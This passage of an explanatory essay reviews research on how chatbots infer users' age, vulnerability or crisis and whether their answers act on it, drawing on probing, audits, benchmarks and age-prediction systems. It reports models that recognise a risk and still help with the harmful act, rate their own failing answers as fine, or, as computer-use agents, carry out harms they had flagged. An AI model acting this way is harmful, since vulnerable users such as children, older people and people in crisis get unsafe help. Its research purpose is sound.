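| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

The shares in the last column are too unstable to support strong conclusions. The gender probe differs from its floor by two points, or about ten of the 480 test conversations, and the difference for age disappears in rounding. Garg relies instead on a simpler comparison, in which every reading probe falls within the floor's margin of error and every control probe falls below the floor.

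Even at the best layer, the probes did no better than counting words, so their accuracy doesn't show that the model must have built a picture of the user. Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy generally rose in later layers, and took this as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text. The word-counting result weakens that argument too.

According to Garg, conversations with role-played users can neither establish that a model has a picture of the user nor rule it out. The role-playing models had instructions to make attributes such as age or gender show, so these appear in the words, and anything that can read those words will score close to the maximum. When Garg trained the word-count classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age and 0.76 for gender, which suggests that it had partly learned GPT-3.5's habits in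 playing such people.

The probes do still show that the model carried some information about the user forward to the point where its answer begins. Each probe reads the activations at a single token that is the same in every conversation, so any difference there between a child and an adult must come from earlier in the text. Garg's result leaves open whether that information is a judgement about age or something closer to a count of childish words. It doesn't affect the Reddit results, because GPT-4 named people's attributes without any training on labelled profiles, which a word-count classifier can't do.

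The same method supports some other claims about what models represent. Garg also re-examined probes that separate true statements from false ones. Researchers had trained these probes on comparisons of numbers and tested them on Spanish–English translations, where the wording of the comparisons doesn't help. Predictions from word counts were no better than chance, at 0.49, while the probes reached 0.97. A convincing test for age would likewise train probes on conversations in which children reveal their age through one set of cues and test them on conversations in which children reveal it through another.

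### Whether the steering result survives

Garg's floor doesn't affect the steering experiments, because they don't depend on how accurate a probe is. When Chen and colleagues changed the model's activations, its answers changed as they expected. The control probes all score below the floor, yet they steered the model better than the reading probes, whose success rates were 80% to 93%. So a probe's accuracy on role-played conversations is a poor guide to whether its direction affects the model's answers.

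Steering has weaknesses too. Pushing the model towards "older adult" might change its representation of the user, or it might just make the model write about things people associate with old age. A strong push across ten layers may also have effects that the ordinary difference between two users never has. Steering still shows that the model can produce different answers for different kinds of people, and that something inside it controls which answers it produces. We need more evidence that the model normally does this based on what it infers about the user.

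In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues have since found similar directions in several open chatbots. Their causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cue's effect on the answer passes through a particular internal representation, suggested that the user model helps determine the responses. The paper's 2025 poster adds a check on Reddit comments by real people who had stated their gender. This avoids the problem with role-play, though a minimum word count would be useful for those comments too.

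In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models multiple-choice questions about the user in each of about 27,000 real conversations and a similar number of adversarial prompts. They then learned a 128-number summary of each model's activations. A second copy of the model, given only this summary and not the conversation, had to give the same answers about the user.

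When the researchers edited the summary to describe a different user, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about that user in 78% of cases, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. However, the edits also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time, and in another of the models, random changes had about half the effect of deliberate ones. Editing the user's apparent intent also affected whether the model refused a request. Compared with the original steering result, this is better evidence that models hold something like a belief about the user and that it influences what they do.

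Holmov and colleagues also give a reason to distrust probes trained on artificial cues. They trained probes like those in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), which studied how stereotypes shape models' guesses about users. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on conversations where the user's attribute was planted in the prompt, but about 0.4 on what the models inferred from natural conversations. A model may represent "I am 15" quite differently from its impression of a fifteen-year-old who never gives her age.

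This study examined what the model believes about the user, whether or not the belief is true, and age was not among its 13 attributes. It describes the models' average user as a European man with a middle income, no strong politics, a neutral mood and harmless intentions. The models held most of these beliefs with low confidence, and the description partly reflects who was in the data. But this average user is much closer to the healthy man asking about fasting than to the girl.

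### How good the picture is

When models have few cues about a person, they tend to fill in the rest. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, then set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Another model judged whether each claim about the person was an over-inference, meaning that it neither restated the facts nor followed from them by one step of common sense. A human annotator agreed with its verdict on 95% of a sample.

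Over-inference made up between 35% and 49% of claims, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rates, at about 35%, and GPT-5.5 was at 38.5%. Across tasks, the rate ranged from 27% for concrete requests like the gift to 59% for imaginative ones like the apartment. The tasks are partly responsible, since nobody could describe a stranger's apartment from three facts without making things up. Because a correct guess also counts as over-inference, these rates measure how readily a model extrapolates from a little evidence about a person, not how often it is wrong.

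Cues can also mislead. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, used three handwritten answers to an extra-credit question on a community-college biology final: "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were 17, 28 and 45. The 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. The 17-year-old wrote that happiness has "numerous interpretations depending on the person" and ended unsure whether he was happy. Lee gave six models a list of the writers' ages and genders and asked them to match each answer to its writer. Separately, Lee asked the models to estimate the ages without the list. An estimate for the 17-year-old counted as right if it was within three years or gave a range that included 17.

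| Model | Answers matched correctly | 17-year-old's answer given to an adult | 17-year-old's age right without a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 90% | 0% |

Random matching would get a third right, so the bottom three models did no better than chance. Yet their average stated confidence was 73% to 88%.

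This is a small case study. The models gave thousands of responses, but all of them were about the same three texts, in which the youngest writer happens to sound the oldest, so the percentages don't show how often models misjudge age in general. Lee did not test people on the task, and many teachers might have made the same mistake. The results do show that several models in use in mid-2026 could mistake a formal style for an adult's, and that even the best models' accuracy depended heavily on the list of ages, which chatbots don't get.

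Lee also tried adding a sentence that told the models to consider that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does for a teacher. The sentence contained no information about these writers, yet GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%, which suggests that it had an ability it wasn't using. On the same texts, the three weakest models did not improve detectably, as one would expect if they lacked the ability. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when Lee added the true context that the answers came from a community-college biology final.

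A wrong best guess doesn't have to lead to a wrong answer, because the threshold in the fasting example was only about 3%. When Lee asked for percentages instead of a single choice, even DeepSeek V4 gave the true writer an average probability of 25%. But the prompt had already listed a 17-year-old among the three writers. A chatbot has to come up with that possibility without a list, and when the models had no list, three of the six never guessed an age close to 17.

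## Whether models act on what they can tell about the user

A model that can estimate that the girl is about fifteen still has to use that estimate when it writes about fasting. Researchers can test this by asking a model about the user, or about the risk to the user, and then checking whether its ordinary answers fit what it said. Several studies from 2026 make this comparison for children, older people and people in crisis. Most of the models they tested could tell more about the user or the risk than their answers took into account, though the reasons seem to vary by case.

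### An audit of five chatbots

Figueira and colleagues tested the free, logged-out versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. They wrote messages as if from children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match each age. Explicit messages gave an age, a birthday or a school year. Implicit ones mentioned a television programme, a video game or a piece of schoolwork typical of that age. The researchers used a script to ask the chatbot to estimate the user's age after each message, and to request a short poem about dogs at the end to check that the chatbot was still answering.

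The researchers ran 1,050 conversations, including some with simulated teenagers and adults. Most contained a single message about the user, and the rest contained a whole series, with the implicit messages first. An age estimate for a child counted as right if it was under 13.

| Child's age | Right after one explicit message | Right after one implicit message | Right after six implicit messages |
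|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | 92% | 16% | 47% |
| 9 | 95% | 6% | 47% |
| 11 | 96% | 3% | 7% |
| All | 93% | 19% | 42% |

When the explicit messages came at the end of a series, accuracy rose to 99%. Yet in 720 conversations with simulated children, no chatbot blocked the user. Two suggested involving an adult, but neither mentioned a parent's consent. After an explicit statement, the chatbots could repeat the child's age when asked but continued as before.

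The charge of "willful ignorance" is also based on how the chatbots behaved when the cues to the user's age were implicit. They willingly estimated the user's age in 46% to 52% of cases when the user was a child, compared with 61% to 73% when the user was a teenager or an adult. The researchers suspect that the companies designed the chatbots to avoid noticing children.

Reluctance to guess accounts for part of the low scores, because a refusal counted as a wrong estimate. After one implicit message, the chatbots were willing to guess 46% of the time and were right 19% of the time overall. If all the right estimates came from willing answers, the chatbots were right in about 41% of the cases where they guessed. By the end of the implicit series, they were willing to guess 62% of the time and were right 42% of the time overall, so on the same assumption they were right in about 68% of the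 cases where they guessed.

But weak cues could also explain the reluctance. A parent or teacher might ask for one short fact about unicellular organisms, whereas someone who wants to rehearse a salary negotiation is almost certainly an adult. A chatbot that guessed only when it had good grounds would guess more often about adults, even if it had no policy on children. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, since the five-year-olds' messages were full of misspellings and the eleven-year-olds' were in correct English.

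The chatbots' writing style is better evidence for the researchers' view. Between 27% and 33% of replies to children contained emojis, slang or other childish language, compared with at most 5% of replies to teenagers and adults. Meta AI wrote like this from the start of its conversations with children, although its average estimate for the five-year-old stayed above 20 until the child gave an age, so something in the messages had changed its replies. It may just have been copying the user's style, much as Bell's travel agency assistant shifted towards the clients' pronunciation. Copying doesn't require an estimate of the user's age. Either way, the change was in tone and did not protect the child.

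One example in the paper looks more like bad arithmetic than evasion. A user gave a birthday in July 2020, and ChatGPT first said the user was 5. It then said it had been joking and that someone born in 2020 would be 16 in 2026.

### Advice that is riskier for older people

Whether an answer suits the user depends more directly on the model than whether a child is blocked. In *GRANDGUARD*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 500 questions to ten models, mostly from 2025. The questions, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark, would be harmless from most adults but risky from an older one. Each contained a sign of the user's age, either explicit ("I'm 78") or implicit, such as a mention of a walker or a fixed income.

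An answer counted as safe only if it named the risk to an older person and did not help with the risky act. Two language models graded the answers, and three researchers decided the 18% of cases where the graders disagreed. The share of safe answers ranged from 22.6% for GPT-4.1-mini to 89.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 43.8% of the questions, but about two-thirds of those answers failed only one of the two requirements. A reply that told the user to wait for daylight and a helper but never mentioned falls would count as unsafe, even though it suits the user well. The safe-answer rates therefore understate how often the models adapted.

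Fan and colleagues then showed the same questions to the models and asked whether each was safe or unsafe, without having them answer it. They define the knowledge–action gap as

gap = share of questions flagged as unsafe − share of answers that were safe

The gap is the difference between two overall rates, so it doesn't measure how often a model flagged a question and then answered it unsafely. The published rates imply that this figure is at least as large as the gap and no larger than the share of questions flagged or the share of answers that were unsafe, whichever is smaller.

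| Model | Questions flagged | Safe answers | Gap | Flagged, then answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.2% | 45.0% | +50.2 | 50.2% to 55.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 63.6% | 28.2% | +35.4 | 35.4% to 63.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.8% | 56.2% | +19.6 | 19.6% to 43.8% |
| Grok 4.1 | 42.2% | 39.2% | +3.0 | 3.0% to 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.6% | 89.8% | −10.2 | 0% to 10.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.4% | 22.6% | −14.2 | 0% to 8.4% |

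Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged at least half of all questions and then answered them unsafely. Grok 4.1's small gap is weak evidence, since the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 42%. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 combined high awareness with answers that were at least as good. GPT-4.1-mini's gap is also negative, but its problem starts with recognition, and the gap is negative only because the model hardly ever flagged a question.

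Asking a model whether a question is risky gives it a hint, just as asking for the user's age does. All 500 questions were also risky, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100% for awareness. Some of Gemini's 95.2% may reflect knowledge that nothing prompted it to use while answering, and some may reflect a general tendency to call questions unsafe.

The models also judged their own answers too leniently. When Fan and colleagues showed them their replies and asked whether these broke their guidelines, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 40.2% of its replies, though 55% had failed the test. The open model gpt-oss-120b flagged 15.4%, though 71.4% had failed. If these models could recognize a good answer and had only failed to produce one, they should have caught more of the failures on review.

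### Recognising a crisis and leaving out the help

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of the hint because it measures recognition from the reply itself. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a clinician revised and weighted a list of specific things a good reply should do, after a language model had drafted most of the items. Three language models then graded the final replies of 25 current models. On a sample of 75 conversations, the graders' judgments agreed with the clinicians' about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

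The 25 models produced 36,337 replies that met every requirement for recognising the crisis, but 35.3% of these left out at least one resource the clinician had asked for, such as a particular crisis line or safety step. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

These omissions are less alarming than they sound. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations and found that 94.5% offered the user some route to human help, though not always in the final reply. If we apply the remaining 5.5% to the 35.3%, about 2% of the recognised crises got no route to human help. More often, the model gave general advice to seek support when the clinician wanted something specific.

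The median model met 94.5% of the requirements about avoiding harmful content, but 46% of those about steps to calm the situation. It did not do better when the danger was more immediate, and scores for users under 18 and for adults were almost identical. The age comparison is weak evidence, though, because the clinicians had asked for much the same resources for both groups.

Rein and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognize what their own replies lacked. For requirements that a model had failed, they showed the model its own reply and the clinician's, unlabeled and in random order, and asked which was the better message to send. Separately, they showed it the requirement and asked which reply met it. In 85% of cases, weighted by the importance of the requirement, the model correctly identified the reply that met the requirement but did not choose it as the better message.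 The model could not tell which reply met the requirement in only 4.1% of cases, weighted the same way.

That result suggests that the models apply a different standard for a good reply, rather than recognizing what the user needs and failing to provide it. Their written explanations defended leaving out resources in 39.4% of cases. The problem therefore seems to lie in the rule for choosing a reply, not in the use of what the models can tell about the user. Training on the preferences of raters who were not in crisis could produce such a standard, though this experiment can't show where it came from.

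The models preferred the reply that met the requirement 10.4% of the time when a clinician wrote it and 34% of the time when another language model did, so taste in writing explains part of why they rarely chose the clinician's. They also tended to favour longer replies. Even when models understood what was missing, they didn't reliably act on it. In conversations where a model had preferred the clinician's reply and named what its own lacked, it received its own explanation and wrote a new reply, which met the requirement only 53.2% of the time.

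A model can even express concern for a user while helping them do something harmful. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) analysed 900 sessions in which vulnerable users sought help from three commercial models to obtain something that could hurt them. In the pattern the paper is named after, the model acknowledges the injustice behind the user's distress, advises against what the user wants to do, and then helps with it in full. Such a reply would meet the first requirement of the grading rule for older people and fail the second.

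### When the model is told the user's age

In all these tests, the model had to notice something about the user. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026) removed that step by adding the line "User feature: user is a teen" to every request. The requests come from *LUCid* (2026), a benchmark in which a model normally has to infer such facts from earlier conversations. In the fasting formula, the probability that the user is a teenager is now 1, so any failure must come from the rule, from use or from the model's knowledge of the world.

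Six models answered 43 requests about alcohol, drugs or sex and 75 ordinary requests for films and television series. A language model judged whether each answer was suitable for someone aged 13 to 17. The researchers then replaced one adjective in each ordinary request, for example changing "engaging TV series" to "explicit TV series", and ran the requests again.

| Model | Unsuitable answers: alcohol, drugs and sex | Unsuitable answers: films and series | Unsuitable answers: "explicit" films and series |
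|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.7% | 58.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.6% | 33.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemma-12B | 11.6% | 85.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.5% | 94.7% | 74.7% |

Every model did worse on the harmless-looking requests, though for Gemini 3 Flash the difference could be due to chance. Four models gave clearly more suitable answers when the user asked for explicit material, mainly because the word "explicit" triggered refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5's improvement was too small to be statistically reliable. Gemini 3 Flash's answers became much less suitable, and it mostly supplied what the user had asked for. Misra and colleagues conclude that how carefully the models treat teenagers depends partly on alarming words in the request, when it should depend on who is asking.

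The middle column looks worse than it is because the judge failed any answer that contained even one title with an adult rating, such as R for films or TV-MA for television. If a model lists ten titles and each has a 15% chance of having such a rating, about 80% of its lists will fail (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80), although most of the titles on them are fine. The rule is also stricter than that of American cinemas, which let a 17-year-old into an R-rated film alone.

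Some of the failing answers clearly used the information about the user. Gemma-12B began one list with "Since you're a teen" and then recommended *Challengers*, an R-rated tennis drama. Gemini 3 Flash listed series that it said many teens enjoy, and described several of them as violent or more adult. Gemma-12B may have lacked information about the film's rating, which would be a gap in world knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash had the relevant facts and recommended the series anyway, so it either applied a looser rule than the judge's or applied none.

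Misra and colleagues compared requests with different adjectives, but not requests with and without the line about the teenager, so we can't tell from their figures how much the models used that line. Changing the adjective also changes what the user wants, and it is reasonable to refuse a teenager who asks for explicit films more firmly than one who asks for cosy ones.

To find out how the changed word affects the answer, the researchers used activation patching, copying the activations at that word from one version of a request into the other. In two open models, this shifted the share of unsuitable answers only when they patched early layers. They take this as a sign that the models react to words more than to meaning. But the model has barely processed a word by the early layers, so replacing its activations there is almost the same as replacing the word. We would expect that to change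 the answer however the model processed the word later.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) reports a more favourable result on whether models use information about the user. Models answered questions about pictures, first with no information about the user and then with a profile. Without the profile, no model scored above 2.6 out of 5 for safety in any of 12 areas. The profile raised every model's scores substantially, so these models could use information about the user when they had it, but they almost never asked for it.

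### Predicting what an uninformed person will do

Psychologists distinguish between having a theory of mind and using it, a difference the tape-and-bag experiments brought out in people. Research on language models makes a similar distinction. *Position* (2024) argues that the usual theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for these models, and it separates *literal* from *functional* theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to answer questions about other people's beliefs and behaviour correctly, and functional theory of mind is the ability to act suitably towards them. In simple games with simple partners, models could be good at either one and poor at the other.

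*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind and uses 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of crisps has gone mouldy inside, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, after learning that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get half of them right.

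| Model | Knows what the person is unaware of | Predicts what the person does | Judges the action fairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50% can't come from guessing. The models with these scores treated Mary as though she knew what they had read in the story. GPT-5, the newest of the 21 models in the updated paper, still did this more often than not when judging her, and did worse than two older reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. A chatbot makes a similar mistake if it knows that long fasts are dangerous for a growing body and writes as though the girl knew it too.

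*EnactToM* (2026) required models to act as agents alongside others who might know different things, rather than only answer written questions about what someone will do. On the hard tasks, seven leading models answered an average of 45% of the questions about beliefs correctly, but none completed any task in all three attempts. On single attempts, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the belief questions correctly and completed 6.7% of the tasks. The tasks also require planning and coordination, so not all of the gap comes from a failure to use beliefs.

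The size of the gap depends a good deal on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) measured it in three small open models. On SimpleToM, accuracy on questions about mental states was 21 to 72 percentage points higher than on questions that required applying them. On a second benchmark, OpenToM, the difference was at most 8.5 points, and slightly negative for one model.

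### How much a reminder repairs

Gu and colleagues tested whether three kinds of prompt would get models to apply what they knew. One was a general instruction to consider the mental state of everyone involved. Another repeated the model's own answer to the first question, for instance that Mary was not aware of the mould. The third was an instruction to think step by step.

The general instruction barely changed how accurately the models predicted behaviour. GPT-4o went from 49.5% to 47.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 67.0% to 68.9%. When the prompt included their own answers about what Mary knew, GPT-4o reached 82.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.9%. So the models could infer what Mary knew, and could usually apply that inference when it was in the prompt, but they didn't make it while answering a different question. Asking them to think step by step didn't reliably help, because the steps could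 also leave out Mary's ignorance. Later models may respond better to general advice, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when Lee told it that writers adapt to their audience.

Even with the reminder, Llama 3.1 405B still judged the person's action fairly in only 25.8% of cases, well below chance. Saxena and colleagues found that worked examples raised a smaller Llama model's accuracy in predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy in judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the examples had brought out a general understanding of other people, one would expect both scores to rise. They also point out that a successful prompt doesn't prove that the model already had all the knowledge it needed.

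*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) found that GPT-4o predicted people's actions well in one setting but much less well in another with the same logical structure. It concludes that the model has no single, consistent account of how mental states lead to behaviour. If other models have the same limitation, making them more inclined to think about the user would help mainly in familiar situations.

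For older users, Fan and colleagues built a safeguard that gives the reminder automatically. A separate model checks each question for risks to an older person and gives the main model instructions before it answers. Safe answers rose from 39.6% to 91.8% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 56.2% to 91.7% for GPT-5.1. However, the instructions identified the question as risky and told the model to explain the risk and offer a safe alternative, which is nearly everything the grading rule required. GPT-4.1-mini improved from 22.6% to 72.0% although it had flagged hardly any of the questions itself, so the safeguard was recognizing the risk for it. gpt-oss-120b had flagged 59% of the questions itself, but it gave safe answers to only 47.8% with the safeguard.

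The safeguard depends on the separate model detecting the risk. OpenAI's general moderation tool caught 5.7% of the risky questions. After the researchers trained another detector, Llama Guard 3, on their own examples, it caught 96.3% and raised few false alarms. When they left the harmless counterparts of the risky questions out of the training examples, it caught just as many, but nearly half of its alarms were false. A detector trained only on dangerous cases may treat every older person's question as dangerous.

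Figueira and colleagues ran a similar trial with children. They instructed a Gemini 3 model to keep a running estimate of the user's age and, once confident that the user was under 13, to direct the child to a parent and end the chat. It did so in 59 of 60 conversations with one explicit message. In the exception, its estimate for a sixth-grader didn't rule out 13. After a single implicit message, it ended only 6 of 72 conversations, all with five-year-olds. In the longer series, it ended every conversation before the fourth request for an age estimate, and so before any child had stated an age. The consumer chatbots had recognised only one of fifteen eleven-year-olds after all six implicit messages. The repeated requests may have helped the model, because adults seldom ask a chatbot to estimate their age three times.

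When users state the relevant fact, then, models mostly lack the disposition to act on it. Instructions alone were enough to make a model act on an explicit age. Models also fail to act on what they can tell in tasks that have little to do with modelling a listener. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and found that, when asked about the same pages, they flagged most of the harms they went on to carry out. A general weakness in acting on their own judgements would explain both failures.

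The case is weaker when the cues are implicit, because a model may not make the inference unless prompted, and some models miss the risk even then. In the crisis conversations, the models mostly stood by the replies that the clinicians' requirements had marked down, so reminding them of what they know would not be enough. Someone has to decide whose standard is right and train the models to meet it. The results for older people suggest that developers can do this without adding a separate safeguard. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged similar shares of the risky questions (75.8% and 79.6%), but GPT-5.1 answered 56.2% of them safely and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 89.8% safely.

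## How much a conversation reveals about who is typing

The consumer chatbots could infer little about who was typing from a mention of schoolwork, because parents and teachers mention it too. Whether better reasoning could have helped, and how much, depends on how many different people send the same words.

Suppose a thousand people type the same question about fasting, and a hundred of them are under 18. A perfect reasoner that knew this but saw only the question would give each person a 10% chance of being a minor. That estimate would be right for the group but wouldn't identify which people were minors. If the reasoner had to classify each person as a minor or an adult, it would make the fewest mistakes by calling everyone an adult, and it would be wrong about all hundred minors. A more capable model can get closer to the perfect reasoner's accuracy but can't exceed it without more information.

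### What one cue adds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a cue should change an estimate. It is simplest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × (share of minors who give the cue ÷ share of adults who give it)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a user is a minor, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that minors are twice as likely as adults to mention a teacher. After one such mention, the odds rise to 2 to 9, a chance of about 18%, so the user is still far more likely to be an adult. Each further cue of the same strength doubles the odds if the cues are independent.

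| Cues, each twice as common among minors | Odds | Chance that the user is a minor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |

It takes four such cues to make "minor" the better guess, and about ten to be nearly certain. In practice it often takes more, because real cues tend to occur together. A father helping with fractions may mention the teacher, the homework, the textbook and Friday's test in one message. A system that counted these as four independent cues would give him a 64% chance of being a minor. Some cues suggest an adult, and one that is half as common among minors as among adults cancels one that is twice as common.

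The value of an explicit statement also depends on who else would make it. Few adults have any reason to tell a chatbot that they are 13, so that statement is strong evidence. "I'm 21" is weaker evidence, because a minor who wants an adult's answer has a reason to say it and most adults never think to. Imagine that 100 of every 1,000 people asking about alcohol are minors, and that 20% of the minors but only 5% of the adults first say they are 21. Then 20 minors and 45 adults would make the claim, and it would raise the chance that the asker is a minor from 10% to 31%. A perfect reasoner could account for these rates, but it couldn't tell which of the 65 were lying.

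### OpenAI's age prediction

A company whose users have accounts can collect cues for weeks instead of judging from one message. OpenAI's age-prediction system does this for ChatGPT. When its wide rollout began on 20 January 2026, OpenAI listed four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, usage patterns over time, and the age the user has stated. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics a user talks about.

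Most of these signals are weak on their own. ChatGPT became public in November 2022, so even one of the oldest accounts could belong to a 17-year-old who signed up at 13. The system relies on combining the signals, and it treats a stated age as one more piece of evidence. It can move an account to the teen version even if the user gave an adult's date of birth and has spent months in the adult version.

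If that happens, the account stays open and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside identity-checking company, with a live selfie or a government ID. The options depend on the country, and in Italy Persona may ask for both. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. The adult will not be misclassified again, but a child who borrows a parent's verified account will get the adult version.

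In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* both repeat the figure. According to The Decoder, the rate was that high "at times", so it may have been lower at others.

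No newer figure appears to be public. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate. In August 2026, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that outsiders don't know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. These teenagers are probably the hardest to detect, since a logged-out user has no account history and a false age is misleading. In the tests for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, accounts that testers had registered as adults never switched over.

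A system could achieve a low miss rate by flagging everyone, so we also need to know how often it flags adults. OpenAI does not seem to have published that figure. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that "more than a few" adult subscribers were put in the teen version, and that some objected to sending a selfie to leave it. The article suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about topics that interest teenagers may trigger the system, but it doesn't give a rate either.

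### How many of the flagged users are adults

In a group of 1,000 users that includes 100 minors, a system that misses 12% of minors and flags 5% of adults as minors would miss 12 minors and flag the other 88. It would also flag 45 of the 900 adults, so 34% of the 133 flagged users would be adults.

The Journal reported the 12% figure. The Decoder reported about 100 million weekly users under 18, and Common Sense Media's assessment gives a total of over 1 billion weekly users. Dividing the first by the second puts the share of minors at roughly 10%, which is only approximate because the two figures date from different months. The 5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

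| Adults wrongly flagged (assumed) | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of all flagged users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | 9 | 9% |
| 5% | 88 | 45 | 34% |
| 10% | 88 | 90 | 51% |

The share of minors matters just as much. If only 20 of the 1,000 users were minors, as might be true of a chatbot for office workers, the same system would flag about 18 minors and 49 adults. Nearly three-quarters of the people it flagged would be adults, even though it recognised each group as well as before.

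Under the 5% assumption, a flag is 17.6 times as common among minors as among adults, so it is about as strong as four of the weak cues in the earlier table combined. A flag raises the chance that a user is a minor from 10% to 66%, and the absence of a flag lowers that chance to 1.4%.

A flag that is wrong a third of the time is good enough for choosing between the two fasting answers. If ten of the hundred minors have an eating disorder and the system misses them at the usual rate, they make up 6.6% of the flagged users, still above the 3% threshold for the careful answer. The same error rate would be harder to defend if the company closed every flagged account.

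Appeals correct only the mistake of treating an adult as a minor. Adults in the teen version have a reason to verify their age, while minors in the adult version usually have no reason to report the error. If 30 of the 45 flagged adults sent a selfie or an ID, the flagged group would shrink to 88 minors and 15 adults, but the 12 missed minors would stay in the adult version.

### Asking the user

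By asking questions, a chatbot can get information that no account signal contains. GPT-4's personality ratings agreed much better with people's own answers when the chatbot had been instructed to draw people out. A chatbot can also ask about a specific problem directly. For example, asking an adult "How have you been eating lately?" might reveal an eating disorder, which an age check would miss.

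The weak point is honesty. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the girl is the one asking about fasting, and the chatbot first asks whether the user has ever had trouble with eating. It gives the careful answer to anyone who says yes and the full facts to anyone who says no. If *h* is the chance that the girl answers honestly, and the man always does, then with the values in the fasting table this policy is worth

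0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × [h × (−5) + (1 − h) × (−100)] = 4.5 + 4.75h

Giving everyone the careful answer without asking is worth 6.4 points, so asking is better only if *h* is above 40%. If the question also loses each user one point through delay and irritation, *h* has to be above about 61%.

A girl who means to stop eating may well lie if she can see that she won't get the numbers if she says "yes". An open question about her week probably has a better chance of getting an honest answer than a yes-or-no question that decides whether she gets them. ChatGPT's question about age at sign-up has the same weakness as that yes-or-no question, and Common Sense Media's testers never had to prove their answers. A chatbot that can't count on honesty does better to ask while giving a careful answer than to make the full answer depend on the user's reply.

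### Memory across conversations

Weak cues can add up over time if the system keeps them. A girl might mention skipping lunch in March, ask about dizziness in April and ask about fasting in May. Together these are good reason for concern, but a chatbot without memory of the earlier conversations has only the question about fasting. Memory may also be the best source of information about isolation, which tends to show in patterns such as months of evening conversations with no mention of a friend.

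A model's memory of past conversations contains nothing about a new or logged-out user. It can also be out of date, for example if a user has since recovered from an illness, and it can combine details about two people who share an account.

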